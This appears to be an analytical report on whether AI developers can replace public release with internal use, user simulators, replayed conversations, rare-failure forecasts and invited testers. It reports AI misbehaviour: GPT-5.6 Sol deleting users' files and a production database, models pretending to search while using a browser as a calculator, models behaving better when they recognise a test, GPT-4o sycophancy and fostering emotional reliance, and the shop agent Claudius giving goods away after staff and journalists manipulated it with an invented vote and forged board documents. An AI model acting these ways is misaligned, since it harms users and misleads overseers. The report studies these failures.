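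These are small shares, but if a developer's 5,000 staff resembled the public, three or four of them would be in the first group every week, and seven or eight in each of the others. Rarity alone can't explain why internal use didn't reveal the problem. An employee in a crisis is unlikely to file a bug report about it, and someone with a delusion may think only the model is making sense. Staff also don't include schoolchildren. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. After his parents sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

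Once OpenAI had tests for these problems, it made progress quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score on a set of deliberately difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% for the 15 August version to 93% for the 3 October version. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI wrote the tests and a program marked the answers, so the clinicians' judgment is more convincing. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The October version came seven months after the first emails, and OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models only then.

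Public use also showed how attached some people had become to GPT-4o. When GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Staff who move to a new version every few weeks have little chance to form such an attachment.

This feedback pushed OpenAI in a worrying direction. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health issues, and customers can now choose a friendlier personality. Only outside users could tell OpenAI that they missed the old model, but wanting it back was poor evidence that it had been good for them.

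### Declines in Claude's quality

In August 2025 and March 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse. They were right both times, and Anthropic's staff and tests had missed the causes. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first decline to bugs in the systems that run its models. Its later report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the second to changes in Claude Code and related products.

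| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Errors in choosing the next word | Late August 2025 | 4–12 September | About 10–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
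| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The server fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a company whose employees had 100,000 conversations a day on the same servers would run into it hundreds of times daily. In the worst hour, after an unrelated change on 29 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

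Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. An employee who got one bad answer would probably have blamed bad luck and asked again. Customers had been complaining since early August, but for weeks Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. With more internal use, staff would have met the fault more often, but it would have been no easier to recognise. Anthropic instead built more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

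In 2026, a difference between the staff and public versions of Claude Code made things worse. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so the model can refer to why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by having the software delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed. By mistake, the software also deleted old reasoning at every later step. The model kept working as it lost the record of why it had made earlier edits, and users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

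Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff use of the product all missed this bug. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

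Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build instead of the version for testing new features. That should expose faults that internal experiments hide, though it would not have avoided the effect of the display change. But staff who use the public build can't find faults in features that customers don't have yet. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Codex. According to its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI saw no immediate evidence for customers' complaints in its own use, and planned to put all employees on the customers' setup until it had resolved the matter.

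Better internal agents might have caught the deletion bug without help from outside users. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and all the relevant code, and the reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

The other two faults of 2026 were errors of judgment. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude Code slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged whether its users cared more about intelligence or speed. Several weeks of internal testing did not reveal the problem with the instruction to write less. When Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a drop of 3%, which would be hard to detect in an A/B test on a few thousand staff.

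InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered the dispute on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic gave its explanation. Anthropic credits the diagnosis to users who submitted feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The many vague complaints had been much less useful.

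### Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026. It had announced the model in June but delayed the release for a few weeks at the US government's request, so its staff presumably had at least that long to use it. Within days of the release, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* reports that an engineer, Bruno Lemos, defended the model to his colleagues and blamed Shumer's settings, and that the model deleted Lemos's production database a few hours later.

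The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned at the time that no reliable evidence showed the model was at fault. OpenAI then investigated a handful of reports, and by 16 July Thibault Sottiaux of the Codex team had explained what happened (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the users had most often given the agent full access to their computer, without automatic review or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch). To create a temporary folder, the model tried to change the setting that tells programs where a user's files are, and mistakenly deleted the user's actual folder.

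Eric Provencher, an OpenAI employee, wrote that he had never seen anything like it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Yet OpenAI's tests before the release had found a similar tendency, though not this particular mistake. In simulations, Sol took seriously unwanted actions, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking, somewhat more often than GPT-5.5 did.

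That mistake is rare because several things have to go wrong together. Suppose one session in ten has full access and no sandbox, the model redefines the folder in one of every 1,000 such sessions, and it then deletes the wrong folder 1% of the time. The mistake would occur once in a million sessions. It would never do damage for staff who always work in a sandbox, however often they used the model.

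OpenAI's own agents may have made the same mistake without anyone noticing, because an agent in a disposable environment can delete its home folder and destroy nothing a person would miss. The command would still be in the trajectory, so the company could have found the fault by searching its records for dangerous commands, including those that did no harm.

The launch also exposed more mundane problems. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Work, a version for office tasks, at about the same time. After 24 hours of reading complaints and studying usage, Sottiaux's team found that customers could too easily select the most expensive settings and use up their limits. The redesigned desktop app had also made chats and projects harder to find. Staff probably didn't have customers' usage limits and had probably watched the new design develop, which would have made both problems hard for them to notice.

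Sometimes a company neglects a use that matters more to the public than to its engineers. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops* reports that in January 2026 Altman said OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing because it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Internal use would tend to reinforce that choice, since a developer's staff use the model mainly for those tasks.

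### A shop with two sets of customers

Anthropic's office shop experiment comes closest to comparing staff and outsiders as users of the same agent. In 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* says the company's employees "are not entirely typical customers". They immediately tried to make Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but they talked it into giving discounts and free goods. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so it claimed to be a person and promised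 to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled, so the agents were still giving money away. Part of the improvement came because customers had begun to tire of haggling. Staff could still fool Claudius. One falsely claimed that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had won the job.

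When staff lost interest in testing the shop, Anthropic took it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the reporter who ran the trial, describes the result in an article republished by To Vima. The older version of Claudius was strict with the first few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut its prices to zero, bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish to give away, and lost more than $1,000.

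After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version with Seymour Cash. It resisted the journalists for a while, until one of them produced forged documents in which a board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The trial lasted three weeks, so this took the journalists at most two weeks, although the system had been making money from sales to Anthropic's staff.

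But Stern also reports that Anthropic had met many of the same problems internally. The forged documents exploited much the same weakness as the invented vote, since Claudius accepted official-sounding claims without checking them. Staff had discovered this type of fault, and the journalists found that Anthropic hadn't fixed it. More use by the same bored employees would probably have revealed little, though new hires might have done as well as the journalists.

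The trial can't separate the effect of being an outsider from the effects of novelty and a larger crowd. Neither the staff nor the outsiders behaved like ordinary shoppers. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspect that the long message history made Claudius lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use.

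### Sorting the cases by cause

Developers tend to explain their failures after a public outcry and seldom describe the faults that staff caught in time, so these cases do not show what share of faults internal use misses. The cases can be grouped by what let each fault through, although some had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases | Would more internal use have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol | Perhaps, if staff worked without sandboxes |
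| Absent groups | Crises among teenagers and other vulnerable users | No |
| Different product settings | Claude Code's deleted reasoning; ChatGPT Work's usage limits | More likely on the customers' version |
| Slow effects | Attachment to GPT-4o | Unlikely |
| Ignored warnings | GPT-4o's sycophancy; the lapsed plan for break reminders | Staff already had evidence |
| Faults that look like bad luck | Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Only with better tests |

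The last cause, the server fault, was frequent, affected ordinary tasks and did immediate damage, so none of the usual explanations for why a company needs the public applies to it. Customers took weeks to make Anthropic see it, even though they used the product far more than any staff could, because each of them had only a few bad answers as evidence.

The easiest causes for a developer to remove by itself are staff using different settings from customers and warnings being ignored. It can give some employees the same product customers get, including its limits, and delay a launch when a tester objects until someone has investigated the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised some version of this. Neither measure would have included a distressed teenager among the testers, or shown in April how a person would feel when the model was replaced in August.

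## Can simulated users, recorded conversations or invited testers replace the public?

A developer can start testing how a new model treats distressed teenagers before releasing it to them. It can have a second model play the teenager, or give the new model conversations that people had with an older one. It can use the model's answers to a thousand questions to estimate how it would handle a hundred thousand. It can also invite or pay outsiders to try the model.

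### Simulated users

A user simulator is a model that plays a human user to test another model. In τ-bench, a popular set of customer-service tasks, the simulator gets written instructions, such as to return an item from a recent order. It writes the customer's messages, while the agent under test replies and looks up or changes records in a shop's or airline's database. A program then checks whether the final database matches the correct outcome. A developer can run thousands of these conversations without involving real customers.

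Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic simulated users are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. A person might start by saying they needed help with a return, whereas a simulator often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once. People were also more likely to blame the agent when a conversation went badly.

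Better simulators are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues tried four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human. The agent did worse with these models than with people, apparently because the models followed the task instructions poorly. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers also told an ordinary model how people differ from simulators. The model became more lifelike in some ways, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

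Simulators also resemble some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the shopping tasks. They chose tasks ranging evenly from easy to hard, so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The rate was 50.6% with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, so a developer that checked its simulator only against this group would have thought it accurate. But the rate was 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% with those aged 55 or over.

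Even there, errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Across all the American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. The researchers had measured difficulty with five simulated runs per task, which probably explains part of the first error. An agent that can do a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, making the task look impossible. But such bad luck would not explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

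The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed the failure to the user alone in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. A developer that relied on simulators might therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping people who have misunderstood something.

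An unrealistic simulator can still pick the better of two versions if it distorts both scores by the same amount. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, with four versions of an agent that had already helped customers with card deliveries. It compared 1,000 real conversations per version with 250 simulated ones. Simulated customers were far wordier, with 15% using at least 200 words, compared with 0.1% of real customers. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst versions, and only swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence because, with only four versions, it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

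Nubank then compared 29 configurations of a newer agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations. It improved the prompt of a promising configuration and A/B tested the result with customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This shows that simulation can find a good candidate, but not whether it rejected a better one, because customers never tried the others.

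Nubank produced a version of the newer agent every 4.4 days, compared with 21.2 days for its predecessor. Simulation probably helped, but the team also had the experience of building the first agent. Nubank still used live tests to make the final decision. Its simulator generates made-up results for actions such as reissuing a card, so it can't show what a mistaken command would do to the bank's real systems.

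### Replayed conversations

A replay test uses messages that real people wrote. The developer takes random conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour. The developer uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real use.

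In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated deployment could predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

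Replay was especially good at predicting whether a type of prohibited content would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused problems before, did so in 7.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model took far less work than replay and predicted the rates about as well. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better where the rate had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these cases, but they can't tell beforehand which they will be.

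OpenAI also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's launch. It registered a set before the launch in March 2026, then improved its method and registered new ones in April. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the results, but the model had been public for weeks.

Some of replay's predictions were far off. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute such errors mostly to differences between the test setup and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

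Replay also wrongly predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, a fault that OpenAI had already been slow to notice in 2025. It forecast a rate of 10.6 in 100,000, compared with 12.6 for the previous model. The true rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's.

Replay has a clear advantage over invented tests because models rarely recognise it as a test, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests. This advantage may not hold when a developer borrows conversations from another company's model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the original model leaves traces that affect how much a conversation looks like a test, even after a new model has rewritten the last nine messages.

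A more basic limitation is that the user was replying to the old model. Suppose the old model told someone with chest pain to call a doctor, and the next recorded message is "I've made an appointment." If the new model says not to worry, that message no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what the person would have written instead. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced only one reply per conversation. They report that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. But they graded single replies, so their results provide little evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation or many weeks.

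The mix of conversations is also out of date. In the formula for a fault's overall frequency, replay uses the new model's failure rates, *r*, but the old model's shares of use, *w*. Suppose 0.01% of conversations are about filing taxes, and the new model gets one in 100 of these badly wrong. Replay would predict one such failure per million conversations. If taxes grow to 1% of conversations because the new model is much better at them, the true figure will be 100 per million.

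Most importantly, a developer has recordings of the public only if it has released a model to the public. It could use someone else's recordings instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. However, OpenAI warns that volunteers may have avoided sensitive subjects and that people now use AI differently. A developer that used WildChat before releasing its own model would also still depend on the public release of ChatGPT.

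OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding trajectories to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in internal use. Letting an untested model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the results of its commands. The simulating model had access to the original trajectory, the code and examples of past results, and a model asked to tell its imitation from the real version did no better than chance. This method can make internal deployment safer, but it can only predict what will happen when people use the model as OpenAI's employees do.

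### Forecasts of rare failures

OpenAI says its replay test can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Jones and colleagues designed their forecasts for failures this rare.

Their extrapolation from the riskiest questions relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each question's probability *p* of producing a bad answer into a score,

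ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. For the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions that score above ψ is roughly a straight line. If that share is 1/*n*, then

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

This is simple to calculate, because on such a line each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should shrink by another quarter, to 2.25, for the riskiest in 10,000, and then to about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, which gives a *p* of about 2%. A developer that asked its 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no bad answers, yet it could predict that someone among 100,000 users will ask a question that goes wrong one time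 in 50.

Across all the sample sizes Jones and colleagues tried, forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are dangerous because they give a developer false confidence. The results also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to score highest.

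Measuring a small *p* takes many answers. If a question gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs tens of thousands of answers to it for a decent estimate. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the risk of each question with fewer answers. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 questions to forecast the risk of the rest. All 7,725 were paraphrases of 309 questions, so the forecast was tested on little that was new.

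Real users are less cooperative, and a sample of staff questions can't substitute for theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release, but forecasting what the public will encounter requires outsiders for either one. A safety team choosing which failures to forecast will think of instructions for making poison gas, but it probably wouldn't have thought of advice to put glue on pizza.

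### Invited and paid testers

Under staged access, real people use a model for their own reasons. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to use the model for defensive security and share what they learned. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

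The partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, not to test the model, though they presumably told Anthropic when it misbehaved. The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the model was useful for security, but Anthropic can learn almost nothing from them about how the model would explain fractions or respond to a lonely user.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says they included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, which the first group had largely lacked. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds Samsung and NATO. The group became more varied, but it was still limited to organisations with important code to protect, so it left out schoolchildren and people using the model at home. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's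 security requirements, which would tend to exclude careless setups like those that let GPT-5.6 Sol delete people's files.

Paying users were due to get GPT-6 Astra within days of the first organisations, so those organisations had little time to find anything except obvious faults.

A developer can fill some of these gaps by paying testers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their groups, and each person had four conversations. A rule of thumb for A/B tests suggests that 160 conversations per group are enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, if half succeed and each is treated as independent. The small samples may explain why the study found no statistically significant differences between countries. The comparison of American dialects combined three age groups, giving over 400 conversations on each side. That was enough to detect a difference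 of about ten points, and the observed difference was 11.

A large AI developer can easily afford much larger tests. Four conversations took a participant 35 to 40 minutes. Two arms of 40,000 conversations each, enough to detect a one-point difference, would take about 12,500 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $250,000.

The harder problem is that paid testers carry out assigned tasks rather than pursue their own needs. The people in both τ-bench studies were playing customers, and someone told to return a lamp doesn't own the lamp or need the refund. They may give up sooner than a real customer, or be more patient because they want to be paid. A developer could instead pay people to use the model for whatever they like and report what goes wrong. That would bring in real needs, but the developer would have to know which groups to recruit. It could easily find Burmese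 speakers, but it could not responsibly recruit teenagers in a crisis to see whether an untested model makes them worse.

### What each substitute covers

| Substitute | Rare faults | Variety of users | Small effects | Slow effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User simulators | Only those that simulated behaviour triggers | Poor for some groups | Large differences only | No |
| Replay tests | Down to about 1 in 200,000 messages | As varied as the earlier model's users | Only in the model's replies | No |
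| Forecasts | Yes, for failures chosen in advance | Only what the sample contains | No | No |
| Invited and paid testers | Few | Yes, for groups the developer recruits | Yes, with enough people | Yes, but no faster |

Simulators are bad at detecting small effects because they are biased, and running more simulated conversations doesn't remove the bias. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate moved by as much as nine percentage points. If the bias differs even slightly between two versions of an agent, that difference can hide a half-point improvement. Replaying recorded conversations is a better way to detect small differences because both versions answer the same message. Replay can show that a new model gives slightly longer answers, for example, but not whether more people finish their homework as a result.

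None of the substitutes makes slow effects appear sooner. A developer can prompt a model to simulate someone who has used a chatbot every day for six months, but the output will only reflect what the model already contains about such people. Paid testers can use the chatbot for six months, but the developer has to wait that long for the results.

The methods work best together. A developer could replay recent conversations to find common faults, use the riskiest conversations to forecast rarer failures, and pay people from groups missing from the recordings to test the model. The first two steps would still depend on how outsiders had used an earlier model, and Nubank's simulator also drew on real customers' conversations.

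## Could a developer automating its research do without public release?

A developer with enough money could probably do without public release for some time if it only wanted models that are better at AI research. Its own work would supply most of the feedback it needed. Revenue from public release would be harder to replace, which is the main reason to expect developers to keep releasing models of some kind.

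The case for staying internal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that is automating its research mainly needs its next model to be better at research.
2. The developer can test that skill on its own work.
3. Releasing a model uses up time, staff and chips that could go into research.
4. So a developer racing to build the most capable AI gains by keeping its best models internal.

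The conclusion follows only if a release also earns the developer less than it costs, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### What the next model needs to be good at

A model that writes better training code helps to build its successor even if it explains fractions badly. A company that wants to move quickly could therefore skip the training in general skills that Patel counts among the costs of a release. That could work for the next model or two. Over many generations, though, a developer that trains only on its own tasks may end up with a model that excels at those tasks but is mediocre at the work other people need done.

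Even research skill can be narrow, as with the agents whose solution to Anthropic's safety problem didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a similar gap from a customer's side. Its author programmed with Claude throughout a year when Anthropic's models improved quickly on benchmarks, but avoided the newest model for most of that time. The author attributes the gap to benchmarks being well specified, unlike a real codebase. One programmer's experience is weak evidence about a model's general quality, but it fits the earlier cases in which a developer's measurements improved while its product got worse.

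A developer might accept a narrow model for now and broaden it later. Suppose public feedback adds ten days to each generation of models. Releasing all of the next ten generations would add 100 days in total, while releasing only the tenth would add ten. But a developer that released only the tenth would learn about ten generations' worth of faults at once. If the models had been misreading vague requests since the first generation, for example, the developer might have built much of its training data and many of its tests on those misreadings.

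### What a developer's own work can test

Internal work is a good test of whether a model can carry out research, since a program can often check the result, but a much poorer test of whether it can choose what to research. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas would be easy and the obstacle would be telling good ones from bad. A PhD student said there is often no way to predict whether an idea will change the field.

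This weakness slows the developer down but gives it little reason to release a model to the public. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form can't tell the developer whether the model picks good experiments. Other AI researchers could, and the developer could invite a few hundred of them to try the model without releasing it to anyone else. However, it might not want to show rivals what the model can do.

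### What a release costs

Preparing a release takes people away from research, and the faster the research is moving, the more progress they give up. If AI has made a team's research ten times faster, six weeks spent on a release means losing as much progress as the team used to make in more than a year. Patel expects leading developers to respond by letting their internal models get further and further ahead of the ones they sell.

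He also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI may begin to automate some white-collar jobs end to end within a year or two. If every new model then threatened another group of workers, a company might worry that a release would provoke the government, whereas internal research would not. Seven researchers in the interview study raised the opposite possibility, that governments would stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that tried.

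Serving customers also takes up chips that could run experiments. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a company would need to charge customers a great deal before selling access became the better use of its chips. But the estimate is a guess made in conversation, and extra computing is worth less once a company has run its most promising experiments.

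OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a developer can gain a lot from having a model to itself. On 5 September 2026, two days after the release began, Thibault Sottiaux of the Codex team wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he added that productivity had jumped so much that his team would ship some of its plans six months early. Sottiaux had a new model to promote, though, and he gave no measurements. The speedup he described was also in launching products. OpenAI used its private advantage to sell more products sooner, and it gave up that advantage by releasing the model.

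OpenAI gave up little by releasing Astra, because it already had a stronger model. On 8 September, it announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, and credited the proof to agents running on a model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Outsiders dispute how OpenAI reached the proof and who deserves the credit. For competitors, the existence of the stronger model matters more than the proof. By the time they can use one generation, the developer may be using the next to do its research. Liberty asks whether such a lead compounds faster than it spreads to others. If it does, a developer can sell every model it makes one generation late and still pull ahead.

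### What AI researchers expect developers to do

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether AI companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, and four expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers, and three of them said it would depend on the company.

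The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. This seems to reflect a looser question, since a company can reserve more of its models and still release some.

The table shows how many of the interviews contained each of the common arguments.

| Why developers would stay internal | Interviews | Why developers would release | Interviews |
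|---|---|---|---|
| To keep an advantage over rivals | 12 | They need revenue and investment | 10 |
| To save computing power for research | 10 | Governments will intervene | 7 |
| To stop others copying or misusing the model | 6 | Their business model or culture favours it | 6 |
| | | Customers in other fields will find valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

None of the arguments for release is that a developer needs users' feedback to build better models. The closest comes from a researcher at a leading AI company, who said that such companies have far less expertise than others in every field except AI, and so have a strong incentive to trade with the rest of the world. But this argument is mainly about where companies can make money.

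The interviews are better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive than of what will happen. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author devised the categories of argument, and Claude sorted participants into those who expected internal use and those who expected release. Most participants were predicting the behaviour of companies they didn't run.

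One of them described a middle course that now looks prescient. A company could keep its large model private and sell a smaller, cheaper one trained on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. The company would still earn revenue, serving customers would take fewer of its chips, and rivals could study only the weaker model. It would also get feedback from customers, though some of the faults they found would exist only in the smaller model.

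### Whether a developer can afford to give up customers

The startup founder in the study thought people overrate the chance that companies will keep their best models secret. The founder said AI companies need to raise about another $20 billion every year, which they do by showing investors growing revenue. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. This money buys computing power, which improves the next model and brings in more money.

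Investors will sometimes pay for research without products. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A start-up can tell its investors this from the beginning, but an established company with millions of customers would have to explain to its shareholders why it was giving up those customers to competitors.

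A simple example shows when that might be worth doing. Suppose two developers have 100,000 chips each. One stops selling its models and uses every chip for research. The other uses half its chips to serve customers, and its revenue lets it triple its total every year. The developer with customers starts with half as many research chips as its rival. It catches up after

ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

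or about seven and a half months, and after a full year it has 50% more. Giving up customers therefore pays off only if the race will be over within months or if investors make up the lost revenue.

Some developers may come to believe that the race will be that short. At ten times the old pace, seven and a half months would bring more than six years of progress. Patel assumes a short race when he claims that the benefits of release are falling, because he thinks a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of its current products. If a company withholds its models and is wrong about how close it is to superintelligence, it will have lost its customers and will soon have less computing power than its rivals.

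Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. Its prospectus warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. By the end of the month, it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to a Reuters report that Global News published. It could do this because it still had plenty to sell, including updated versions of Fable and Mythos released on 9 November. The pause was meant to last until Anthropic had better filters against misuse. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing such a pause from one meant to protect a lead, since in both cases the company uses models that its customers can't.

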